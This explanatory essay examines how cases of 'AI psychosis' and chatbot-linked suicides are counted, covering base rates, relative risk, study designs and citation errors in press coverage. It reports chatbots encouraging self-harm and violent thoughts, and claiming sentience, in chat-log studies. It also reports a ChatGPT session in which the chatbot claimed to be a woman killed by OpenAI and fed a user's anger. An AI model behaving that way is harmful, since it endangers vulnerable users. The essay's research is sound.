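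The published description of a smaller survey's result does not match the question respondents were asked. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked members whether they had treated anyone whose "beliefs or symptoms were influenced by" AI, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes those 31 as having encountered someone "using AI for mental-health purposes", either directly or through a close colleague. A patient who practises breathing exercises with ChatGPT fits the second description but not necessarily the first.

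### How awareness raises the count

The number of Danish notes mentioning chatbots rose over the study period. Østergaard said in the press release that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among the staff who wrote the notes. He also called the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". Both can be true, because greater awareness can inflate the trend while most cases still go unrecorded.

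If *T* is the true number of cases in a year, *a* the share of patients whom clinicians ask about chatbots, and *d* the share of those asked who disclose what happened, the number recorded is roughly

*R* = *T* × *a* × *d*

If there were 200 true cases a year and half of the patients disclosed when asked, clinicians would record five cases by asking 5% of patients and 25 by asking 25%.

Publicity also affects which chatbot uses clinicians record. A clinician who has just read about AI psychosis will probably note a patient's conversations with a chatbot about being a prophet, but still leave out help with a shopping list. Harmful uses could therefore make up a larger share of recorded uses without becoming more common among patients.

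Several sources now encourage clinicians to ask patients about their AI use. Sakata told Slow Boring, in *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, that clinicians should ask about AI "the way we ask about alcohol or sleep". epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) gives doctors similar advice, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* lists topics to cover, including attachment and grasp of reality.

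This is sensible clinical practice, but a hospital that adopts it should expect recorded cases to jump, and the jump would not by itself be evidence of an epidemic. Later figures would be more useful than today's if staff asked every patient the same questions year after year. A further rise would then be harder to attribute to greater awareness, and the hospital would also know how many of its patients used chatbots without trouble.

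### Estimating from acquaintances

People who never see a clinician are missing from all these counts. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to reach them in 2025 by asking his readers about people they knew. Epidemiologists use a similar technique, called network scale-up, for groups that are hard to survey directly. If *n* respondents each know *m* people and together report *C* cases, the estimated share is

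*p* = *C* / (*n* × *m*)

Alexander did not name the subject in his invitation, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 395*, to avoid attracting people with a story to tell. Readers had to commit to answering before they saw the questions. Of the 4,156 people who responded, 1.7% said that they, a family member, a co-worker or one of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

Scott Alexander assumed in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* that a respondent's family and co-workers came to 50 people on average, which brought the number of people per respondent (*m*) to 150 and the total to 623,400. Respondents reported 77 cases, or about one in 8,000 people. He reasoned that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

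That is his loose estimate. For a strict one, he read the descriptions of 66 cases that were clear enough to classify and set aside six that did not seem psychotic. The remaining 60 were as follows:

| Alexander's classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but major risk factors | 19 |
| No known risk factors; odd ideas, but mostly normal | 16 |
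| No known risk factors; now fully psychotic | 6 |

The last group is 10% of the 60, so Alexander put the strict rate at one in 100,000 a year. With only six cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of that to twice as much. The classification also depends on what a friend knew and chose to mention, and friends often don't know about earlier psychiatric treatment.

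Alexander tested the method by asking how many people close to the respondents were called Michael or had an identical twin. The answers implied rates of 1.2% for Michaels and 0.3% for twins, close to the true US rates of 1.3% and 0.4%. This is decent evidence that 150 was a reasonable guess for the average number of people close to each respondent. If the true average were 75, the estimated rate would double.

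The test is less reassuring about the number of cases, because people know whether a friend is called Michael but may not know that the friend believes ChatGPT is a god. Alexander accepts that his estimate covers only psychosis that friends would notice. Respondents may also overcount. Someone who remembers a dramatic breakdown may include a distant acquaintance among their 100 closest friends, which they would have no reason to do for a Michael.

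He raises other objections himself. His readers use AI more than most people and are richer and better educated, though he expects their friends and relatives to be less unusual. Two readers might report the same person, but he thinks this is unlikely to matter much because his readers live all over the world. The time period is a bigger problem. ChatGPT had been public for more than two and a half years, and if the 77 cases were spread over two years, the yearly rate would be half his estimate.

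Alexander offered the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate when no other estimate existed, and that is a reasonable way to use it. The rate covers everyone the respondents knew, including people who never used a chatbot, so multiplying it by ChatGPT's 800 million users does not give the number of cases.

Alexander's loose definition gives a rate of 0.01% a year, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013% over more than three years. Vanderbilt's figure should be much higher, because psychosis is far more common among psychiatric patients than among bloggers' friends. The figures are close partly because Alexander's definition includes people with strange ideas who would never need hospital care. The hospital's records probably also miss many cases, and Alexander's respondents may have reported too many.

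### Emergency visits, insurance claims and prospective studies

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have counted these cases from emergency visits or insurance claims, or by following a group of patients forward in time. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, included 119 works, many of them conceptual papers or tests of how chatbots reply to invented patients. According to its abstract, the articles on AI psychosis propose possible links between chatbots and delusions.

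Insurance claims would be a poor source, because they list diagnoses and treatments, and "AI psychosis" has no billing code. Emergency department staff write free-text notes that researchers could search as the Danish team did, though the results would again depend on which clinicians asked about chatbot use. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous contrasts press accounts with his own impression: "what we're seeing in emergency departments and outpatient clinics seems very different". A count of emergency visits could test that impression.

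Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include patients' chat logs. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford are already studying such logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The logs should show whether a delusion appeared in the conversation before or after the chatbot began to endorse it. Clinicians' notes seldom record this. To estimate how common such cases are, researchers would also need logs from patients who used chatbots and did not get worse.

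## Coincidence, causation and the 1,500-a-week figure

The best-known number about ChatGPT and suicide is an estimate Sam Altman made in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, released on 10 September 2025. It did not come from chat logs, lawsuits or medical records. According to the transcript on The Singju Post (2025), when Carlson asked what he worried about, Altman began with 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and "About 10% of the world talking to ChatGPT". From these he estimated that, "assuming this is right", 1,500 people a week were using ChatGPT and still killed themselves.

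Altman reached 1,500 a week by multiplying a base rate of 15,000 by 10%, the share of the world's people who use ChatGPT. The calculation didn't require any data from conversations. Almost seven weeks later, OpenAI published its estimate from actual conversations, that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning.

Altman then guessed that the 1,500 had talked to ChatGPT about suicide: "They probably talked about it. We probably didn't save their lives." But his sum counts every ChatGPT user who died by suicide, including any who had only asked for a recipe. Many suicidal people tell nobody. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* quotes a newspaper profile of Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist who lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years. None of the three had told him that they intended to harm themselves. People may confide more readily in a chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg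 did, but Altman's sum doesn't show how many do.

### Expected deaths among users

The expected number of deaths is the number that would occur among users if chatbots had no effect on suicide. For *N* users and a yearly suicide rate *r*, it is

*E* = *N* × *r*

More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* page. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that is roughly 8.8 per 100,000. NPR and Morrin et al. both put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. Applying that rate to those users gives about 79,000 deaths a year, or 1,500 a week.

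Altman reached the same answer with slightly different inputs. Roytburg (2025) reported the interview for Fortune in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* and added WHO's yearly total in brackets. That total is about 13,800 a week, so Altman's 15,000 was a little high. His 10% is a little low for 900 million users, and the two differences roughly cancel out.

The result also grows with ChatGPT's audience. It would be about 1,350 a week with 800 million weekly users, as in October 2025, and about 1,700 with a billion, as in September 2026. If everyone on Earth used ChatGPT, it would be 13,800, because everyone who died by suicide would be a user.

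All of this assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as the world's population, and they probably don't. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and few of them die by suicide or use ChatGPT, so leaving them out raises the rate. But IASP's *World Suicide Prevention Day Facts Figures 2025* (2025) reports that 56% of suicides occur before age 50, while roughly three quarters of the world's people are younger than that. The rate is therefore higher among people aged 50 and over, who may use ChatGPT less.

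Country matters too. Low- and middle-income countries had 73% of the world's suicides in 2021, but they have more than four fifths of its people, so the rate is higher in rich countries. In the United States it was 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

| Group whose suicide rate users are assumed to share | Rate per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year among 900 million users | Expected deaths a week |
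|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 8.8 | 79,000 | 1,500 |
| Everyone aged 15 to 49 | about 9.8 | 88,000 | 1,700 |
| Everyone aged 15 or over | about 11.7 | 105,000 | 2,000 |
| People in the United States | 14.2 | 128,000 | 2,500 |

The number could also be higher if lonely people use chatbots more than others do, or lower if some severely ill people don't use them at all.

### Relative risk and excess deaths

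The relative risk, *RR*, is the users' risk of suicide divided by the risk that the same people would have had without chatbots. A value of 1 means no overall effect. Excess deaths are those beyond the expected number:

excess deaths = *E* × (*RR* − 1)

With 79,000 expected deaths, a 1% rise in risk (*RR* = 1.01) would mean about 790 more deaths a year, or 15 a week, and a 1% fall would mean about 790 fewer. Even with a count of every suicide among ChatGPT's users, it would be hard to tell the rise from the fall, because the expected number could be 79,000 or 128,000, depending on who the users are.

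Excess deaths are also a net figure. If chatbots caused 5,000 deaths and prevented 5,000 others, the relative risk would be 1.

The known cases cannot show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. Wikipedia's list has 14 suicides that followed conversations with a chatbot, collected over several years. Comparing 14 with 79,000 does not show that chatbots are nearly harmless, because a death gets onto the list only if someone finds the conversations and makes them public. Hundreds of extra deaths a year could go unnoticed.

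The number of published chat logs does not rule out coincidence. If one in 20 of the users who die by suicide had told ChatGPT about their plans, there would be about 4,000 such logs a year even if ChatGPT had made no difference to anyone. Defenders of the game Dungeons and Dragons made a similar base-rate argument in the 1980s.

National suicide rates are no better as a test. The United States has about 48,000 suicides a year. If half of the people who died were chatbot users, a 1% rise in users' risk would add 240 deaths and move the national rate from 14.2 to about 14.3 per 100,000. A yearly count of about 48,000 typically varies by more than 200 through chance alone. A 10% rise would add about 2,400 deaths, which is easier to see, but an unrelated fall in suicides could hide it. A flat national rate is therefore evidence mainly against a very large effect.

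Worldwide statistics are too old to show whether chatbots have affected suicide rates. Dawn's *More than one in every 100 deaths globally is due to suicide* (2025) reports WHO's estimate of 727,000 suicides in 2021, then the latest year with data, and WHO's statement that global rates had fallen somewhat. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, and WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* (2026) still gives "more than 720 000" suicides a year. The base rate behind the 1,500 figure therefore seems to predate ChatGPT.

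### Arguing from the details of one case

A chatbot could have caused a particular death even if chatbots on average prevent suicides. Similarly, a doctor can establish that a patient died of an allergic reaction to peanuts without knowing whether eating peanuts raises or lowers the national death rate.

If the relative risk were 1.01, about one in every 101 suicides among users would be an excess death. Knowing only that a person who died by suicide had used ChatGPT would then be a very weak reason to blame it. The details of the case can change this a great deal, including whether the person's state worsened before or after the conversations began, whether the chatbot introduced an idea or repeated one, and whether the person then acted on what it wrote.

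*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes the background to one of the deaths on Wikipedia's list, in which police shot a man who ran at them with a knife. ChatGPT had claimed to be a woman killed by OpenAI and had told him, "You should be angry." His grievance came out of these conversations, which makes it hard to call the connection a coincidence. But he already had diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, so he might have had a crisis over something else if he had never used ChatGPT. The details are strong evidence that ChatGPT shaped this crisis, but weaker evidence that he would have lived without it. The causal link is clearer in Thongbue Wongbandue's fatal fall, because he probably would not have set out for the train if the chatbot had not invited him.

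With complete logs, researchers can examine the order of events more closely. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose relatives did. One of them had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers wrote 28 labels, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a language model apply them to every message. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. It encouraged violent thoughts a third of the time when users disclosed them.

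The logs record the encouragement, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on relatives' memories. But the study cannot show whether such replies made people ill, because it has no logs from similar users who stayed well. Everyone in it had come forward, or had a relative come forward, because something had gone wrong, and the researchers set aside logs that showed no sign of delusions. The order of events can also be unclear. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations, and Moore and colleagues accept that such claims could either prolong a conversation or result from its length.

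### Studies that could measure an effect

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, August 2026) reviews research on chatbots and suicidal young people. The reviewers work at Crisis Text Line, an American charity that supports people in crisis by text message. They found no prospective research on how chatbots affect young people's risk of suicide or their willingness to seek help. The studies they reviewed mostly test how chatbots reply to messages that researchers wrote.

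Several other designs could measure an effect on real people.

#### Comparing people who died with people who did not

In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have died by suicide (the cases) and find living people of the same age, sex, country and psychiatric history (the controls). They then compare the two groups' chatbot use over the same weeks. Suppose that 60 of 200 cases had long emotional conversations with a chatbot in the last month, against 35 of 200 controls. The odds ratio is

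(60 × 165) / (140 × 35) ≈ 2

Because suicide is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so this would suggest that such conversations are associated with a doubled risk.

An association between chatbot use and suicide would not show that chatbots cause suicide, because people who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot for comfort. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the replies received by people who died with those received by people who also told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but survived. This comparison could show whether certain replies are more dangerous than others, which a company can act on, but it would not measure the overall effect of chatbots.

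The chat logs are essential here. Relatives often don't know what someone typed, and a survivor's memory may change after reading about a lawsuit.

Researchers can also conduct a psychological autopsy, in which they interview relatives, friends and clinicians and read medical records to reconstruct the state of mind of someone who has died. Chat logs would add things the person told nobody else. But relatives know that the person died by suicide and may settle on the chatbot as an explanation, particularly if the press has suggested it. Asking the families of people who died in accidents the same questions would show how often chatbots come up when suicide is not involved.

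The smaller the effect, the more deaths a study needs to detect it. If half of the controls use chatbots, researchers need about 140 deaths and 140 controls for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. They need about 7,000 deaths for a 10% rise and more than 600,000 for a 1% rise, which is most of the world's suicides in a year.

A 1% effect would be hard to detect even in a very large experiment. If OpenAI gave a new safeguard to a random half of its 900 million users for a year and somebody recorded every suicide, each half would have about 39,500 expected deaths. The two totals would typically differ by about 280 through chance, and a 1% effect would change one of them by only 395.

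But an average rise of 1% could come from a much larger effect on a few people. Suppose that 900,000 users, one in a thousand, were already at ten times the average risk and that talking to ChatGPT doubled their risk. That would cause about 790 extra deaths a year, the same as a 1% rise among all 900 million. A study of 140 deaths within that group could detect the doubling. Researchers are therefore more likely to detect an effect by studying heavy users or people in crisis than by studying everyone with an account.

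#### Comparing a person with themselves

Another design compares each person's periods of heavy chatbot use with their periods of light use. Childhood, genes and long-standing illness are the same in both, so they cannot explain a difference.

For suicides, researchers could compare the last week of a person's life with an earlier week. If, among 100 people who died, 40 used a chatbot heavily only in the last week and 15 only in the earlier one, the estimated odds ratio would be 40 divided by 15, or about 2.7. The other 45, whose use was the same in both weeks, don't affect the estimate.

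Anything that changed between the two weeks could still explain the result. A person whose relationship has just ended may spend all night talking to ChatGPT and also become suicidal, without either causing the other. Asking volunteers about their mood several times a day would help show which came first, though a study like this would measure suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not death.

Morrin and colleagues propose a system that could supply data for several of these designs. Clinicians would report suspected cases, and patients who agreed would donate their transcripts. Researchers would link these to records of hospital admissions and self-harm. They also propose supervised experiments with chatbots set to different levels of flattery. Participants would report how certain they felt of a belief and how much they wanted to keep talking. Such an experiment could identify a cause of worsening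 delusions without relying on data about deaths. Morrin and colleagues warn against relying on transcripts alone, because the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

#### When a company changes or withdraws a model

When a company replaces a model, millions of users get a different chatbot on a date they did not choose. If self-harm among them changes suddenly at that point, their private circumstances are unlikely to be the reason. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) gives the dates for GPT-4o, the model involved in several of the lawsuits. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and scheduled its withdrawal from the service that other companies' software uses for February 2026. The effect of this staggered and partly reversed change is harder to study than that of a single, permanent replacement.

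Withdrawing a model can itself distress people who were attached to it. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 times a company changed or shut down an AI companion, and analysed 19 of them using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. They compared the 90 days before each change with the two weeks after it. To allow for wider trends, they also tracked Reddit forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

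The odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5% on average when a change took effect. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%, so the increase is probable but not certain. The rise was about 46% larger after changes that took away something users relied on for the relationship, such as a model or romantic role-play, than after other changes, with an interval of roughly 10% to 91%.

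These figures measure changes in the language of forum posts and don't measure anyone's health. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access or it had provoked a documented bad reaction, so the average probably overstates the effect of a typical update. Upset users may also be more likely to post after a change, which would raise the share of suicidal posts even if no individual felt worse. People who lose an AI companion often describe the loss as a death. Because the software searched for words and phrases typical of a suicide support forum, it may have misclassified some mourning as suicidal thoughts.

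The study is still relevant to using the end of GPT-4o as a test. A rise in self-harm in the two weeks after the model was removed would not show that it had been protecting people over the long run, just as withdrawal symptoms do not show that a drug was good for someone. Researchers would need to follow users for months.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers looked at what happens when people take up a companion. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika", a companion app, and examined their posts for a year before and after they first posted in a Replika forum. The researchers matched 1,984 of them with three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. The matching took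 account of earlier signs of distress as well as vocabulary and posting habits. The estimate of the effect is a difference between two differences:

effect = (after − before, Replika users) − (after − before, comparison group)

Suicidal language rose more among Replika users than in any comparison group, with an estimated extra rise of 0.61% to 1.39%. Language about loneliness and depression also rose more.

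This is better evidence than a collection of cases, because it has a comparison group and a record from before people joined. But the method removes only the constant differences between the groups. One of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had lost a partner and then created a chatbot girlfriend with a similar personality. A bereavement like that could lead someone to Replika and to suicidal thoughts in the same month. The date used for each person is also that of their first post in a forum, not their first use of the app. And Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, early in the period the researchers searched for users, so some of the despair may have come from losing a companion rather than from having one.

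### Thirty students who said a chatbot stopped them

In the same interview, Altman told Carlson that he heard "all day" about lives that ChatGPT had saved. People who believe that a chatbot saved them can write to the company, unlike people who died after using one, so such stories have the opposite bias to a list of deaths.

The most prominent figure for lives saved comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 adult students who used Replika, conducted in late 2021. Thirty of them, or 3%, wrote without being asked about it that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One believed it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion. The abstract describes the result as Replika having "halted their suicidal ideation", but ending suicidal thoughts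 is different from preventing an attempt, and many people who have such thoughts never attempt suicide.

Nobody prompted the 30 students, so they were not simply agreeing with a leading question, and others with the same experience may not have mentioned it. That is a good reason to take them seriously, but the accounts are still claims about what would have happened without Replika, which the students could not observe. A bereaved parent likewise cannot observe what would have happened without ChatGPT.

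The recruitment method also made positive reports more likely. The researchers emailed people on a list of the app's users, offered a $20 gift card and accepted only those who had used Replika for more than a month. This excluded anyone who felt worse and deleted the app after a week, as well as anyone who had died. The researchers sorted the students' answers into four levels of outcome, all of them benefits, and reported complaints separately. They did not compare the students with similar students who did not use Replika.

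The worldwide rate of suicide attempts gives a rough check on the number. WHO's *Suicide prevention* page estimates 20 attempts for each suicide, which works out at about 14 million attempts a year, or 0.18% of the world's population. At that rate, 1,006 people would make about two attempts a year, and 30 prevented attempts would be 15 times as many. The students may well have been at much higher risk than average, since 90% of them counted as lonely, and some had probably used Replika for more than a year. But some of the 30 were also likely describing moments that would have passed without an attempt.

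Counting 3% of all Replika users as lives saved gives an implausible total. The app had almost 25 million users, so 3% is about 750,000 people, which is more than the number who die by suicide worldwide each year.

The survey also does not describe today's chatbots. In 2021, Replika combined a language model with dialogues written by clinical psychologists, and it referred users to a crisis line when they typed certain words. A referral does not prove that the user benefited, either. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none of whom reported calling a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested.

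Surveys also produce large figures for harm. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This figure and Replika's 3% measure different things, so comparing them does not show that chatbots do five times as much harm as good. The adolescents reported what a chatbot had written, which researchers could check against the logs, and encouragement does not always lead to self-harm. Replika's 3% comes from students who reported an attempt that did not happen, which researchers cannot confirm from logs.

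A randomised trial could test the benefit directly, by giving a companion app to half of a group of students and counting suicide attempts in both halves. If the students attempted suicide at the world's average rate and the app cut attempts by half, researchers would need about 28,000 students in each half to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If the students were at ten times the average risk, 2,800 in each half would be enough.

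## How figures change as they are cited

Most readers see a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15% in an article about it, and the writer may have taken it from another article. Each time a writer repeats the figure, they may drop a condition or change a word. News stories seldom list their sources, so researchers have mostly studied this process in scientific papers, whose reference lists show which earlier work each paper relied on.

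### Papers that cite papers

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a single belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. Many researchers thought that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the muscles. Greenberg collected the English-language papers on the question from PubMed, a database of medical research, and mapped which cited which.

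He found 242 papers and 675 citations, which formed 220,553 paths supporting the belief, according to the abstract as quoted in Good Authority's *bias in citation networks*. A path is any chain of citations from one paper to another. If A cites B and B cites C, there are two citations but three paths, and the number of paths grows quickly as chains get longer. Ten generations of two papers, with each paper citing both papers in the generation before, would have only 20 papers and 36 citations, but 1,024 paths from the last generation to the first. Someone who finds a claim in dozens of papers may be seeing the same few experiments cited through different papers.

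Greenberg found that authors tended to ignore papers that weakened or refuted the belief, which he called citation bias. Papers without data on the question spread the belief widely (amplification). Some authors cited a hypothesis as established fact, a form of what he called invention. The ten most authoritative papers all supported the belief, though only four presented primary data.

This was one belief about one disease, but others have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Only two of the network's citations were to an article that questioned the operation.

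The closest parallel to harm figures comes from research on two irrigation statistics. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. The study covered 3,693 documents that made one of these claims or were cited for one. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in a document with no supporting data, and many of those documents did not contain the number. At least six works cited a United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report does not contain it.

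Puy and colleagues also found that hedged claims became flat ones on 9% of the paths, as when "approximately 70%" turned into "70%". On about 8%, writers added a hedge. Other changes affected what the number measured. One paper turned a share of calories into a share of food production, and several confused the water that farmers withdraw, some of which flows back to rivers, with the water that they use up.

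A badly sourced number can still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated irrigation's share of water withdrawals from the available data, they got a range of 45% to 90%, which includes the cited 70%. Their own paper also changes the denominator of a figure. In the opening summary, about 1.5% of the documents cited for the two numbers provide data, but in the results the 1.5% is a share of only the documents where a chain of citations ends.

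### The Woozle effect

In 1979 Beverly Houghton used the name "Woozle effect" for the mistake of treating repeated citation as evidence. The name comes from A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh*, in which Pooh and Piglet follow tracks in the snow that they believe a Woozle made. More tracks keep appearing because the two are walking in circles and following their own footprints. Richard Gelles, who studied family violence, described how the mistake happens. One researcher reports a finding, another cites it without the original qualifications, and later writers cite both until the finding looks like a general truth.

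The best-known example is a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. According to Becker's BMJ editorial, it reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, roughly a third of whom had received narcotics. In 2017 Leung and colleagues examined how later authors had used the letter and found 608 citations up to March of that year, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. Of these, 72% presented the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital.

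The 81% is the more damaging figure. The letter did report that addiction was rare among inpatients, so an author who repeated that finding about inpatients quoted it correctly. The mistake was applying it to people who took opioids at home for months or years, about whom the letter contained no data.

Citations of the 1980 letter on painkillers more than doubled in 1996, the year the painkiller OxyContin went on sale. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis* quotes researchers who believe the citation pattern "contributed to the North American opioid crisis". This is plausible, but a count of citations cannot show how many doctors changed their prescribing because of them. OxyContin's manufacturer was also citing the letter in its marketing, which would have influenced doctors regardless of what they read in journals.

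### How often citations are wrong

A quotation error is a citation to a source that does not support what the author claims. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared citations in medical papers with their sources. It estimated that 25.4% of citations had errors and 11.9% had major errors, where the source did not support the claim at all. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated lower rates of 16.9% overall and 8.0% for major errors.

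Baethge and Jergas found a lower error rate because they had changed the denominator, not because medical authors had become more careful. A paper refers to each of its sources about 1.56 times on average, and many of the studies had counted wrong quotations but divided by the number of sources. If a set of papers quotes 100 sources 156 times and gets 25 of the quotations wrong, there are 25 errors per 100 sources, but only 16% of the quotations are wrong. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 result using the number of quotations, it fell to 17.0%, and they found no improvement since the 1980s. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had already criticised dividing wrong quotations by the number of sources and estimated an error rate of 14.5%.

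Minor errors include confusing one unit with another, which also happens in counts of lawsuits and chats. In a 1985 study, researchers found a paper that referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Raters agree less about minor errors than about major ones, and in one study their agreement on minor errors was poor (kappa 0.26). The 8.0% rate for major errors is therefore probably more reliable than the 16.9% rate for all errors. Both rates are averages of very different results, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find an overall rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

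Errors accumulate when writers rely on each other instead of the original. If every retelling had an 8% chance of introducing a major error and nobody corrected any, about a third of claims would be wrong after five retellings. The real share may be lower, because some writers do check. Journalists may also make errors at a different rate from medical researchers, since they work faster but often have an editor who asks where a number came from.

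### What copied misprints prove

A distinctive mistake can show where a writer got a piece of information. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!* (2002), used such mistakes to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite. Of 4,300 citations to a famous physics paper, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to make the same error in a four-digit page number by chance, so most of the repeats must have been copied.

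Let *D* be the number of different misprints and *T* the total number. If the first person to make each misprint had consulted the original paper and everyone who repeated it had not, the share of citers who consulted the original is

*R* ≈ *D* / *T* = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

Versions of the model that allow someone to copy a reference and also add a new misprint gave 0.22 and 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20% of those who cited the paper had read it.

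The misprints are strong evidence that people copied references, but weaker evidence of whether they read the paper. A physicist could read the paper and later copy the reference from a colleague's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that copying saved hardly any effort before the internet, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. They also defined a reader broadly, as anyone who had at least taken the reference from the original or another trusted source. Their estimate therefore measures where people got references, and it could overstate or understate how many read the paper.

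In a later paper, *An introduction to the theory of citing* (2007), they wrote more cautiously that repeated misprints are "most likely" copied from another reference list. They also accepted that a sample of citations with misprints underrepresents people who read the original.

Other estimates of copying vary widely. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes a study by Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a famous book and another work whose title the book gave incorrectly. According to *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, 34 of them (23%) repeated the mistake. Hoerman and Nowicke looked for a misquoted passage instead of a misprint and found copying in six papers out of seven. Simkin and Roychowdhury think Broadus's figure is too low because people could have copied the reference from somewhere other than the book. They may be right, but a sample of seven is too small to support the higher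 figure.

### OpenAI's percentages in the press

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI reported that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Journalists had to convert these percentages into numbers of people, and the last two groups were easy to confuse because their percentages were identical.

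#### How 1.2 million became 2.4 million

Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs of…* (2025) was the first report of the announcement, according to Futurism. A forum thread about the article quotes a sentence from the original version, in which 2.4 million people were "possibly expressing suicidal ideations or prioritizing talking to ChatGPT" over loved ones, school or work. Wired got this figure by adding two groups of 1.2 million. OpenAI had warned that its categories overlap, so the true total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 2.4 million. The sentence still described both groups, and Wired separated them the next day.

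Landymore's article for Futurism, *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering…*, reported the combined number as "2.4 million people are confiding in the chatbot about suicidal thoughts". It left out Wired's "or" and so counted people whose only sign was attachment to ChatGPT among those with suicidal thoughts, which doubled OpenAI's estimate for suicide.

The 2.4 million figure can be traced to its source, like the misprints Simkin and Roychowdhury studied. OpenAI never published it, so Landymore almost certainly took it from Wired, whose calculations the article credits. Landymore may still have read OpenAI's post, which the article quotes with small mistakes, such as "psychosis and mania" for "psychosis or mania".

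The Indian news site South First kept both halves of Wired's sentence but attributed it to OpenAI, writing that the company "warned" of the 2.4 million. Wired's reporter also described relatives blaming the chatbot for people's delusions, and South First presented that passage as OpenAI's words too.

South First also gave 560,000 as the number of users dependent on ChatGPT, but that is the figure for psychosis or mania. Geekflare's *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Weekly* contains the same error. OpenAI's percentage for attachment gives 1.2 million users, more than twice the number in both articles.

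The newsletter NextWave AI went further than Wired and added all three groups together, again without allowing for overlap, to get "nearly three million people" with serious mental health challenges each week. It then applied the percentages to about 1.5 billion users of all the major AI services, although nobody had measured whether people use those services the same way they use ChatGPT.

#### Suicidal thoughts inside the 0.07%

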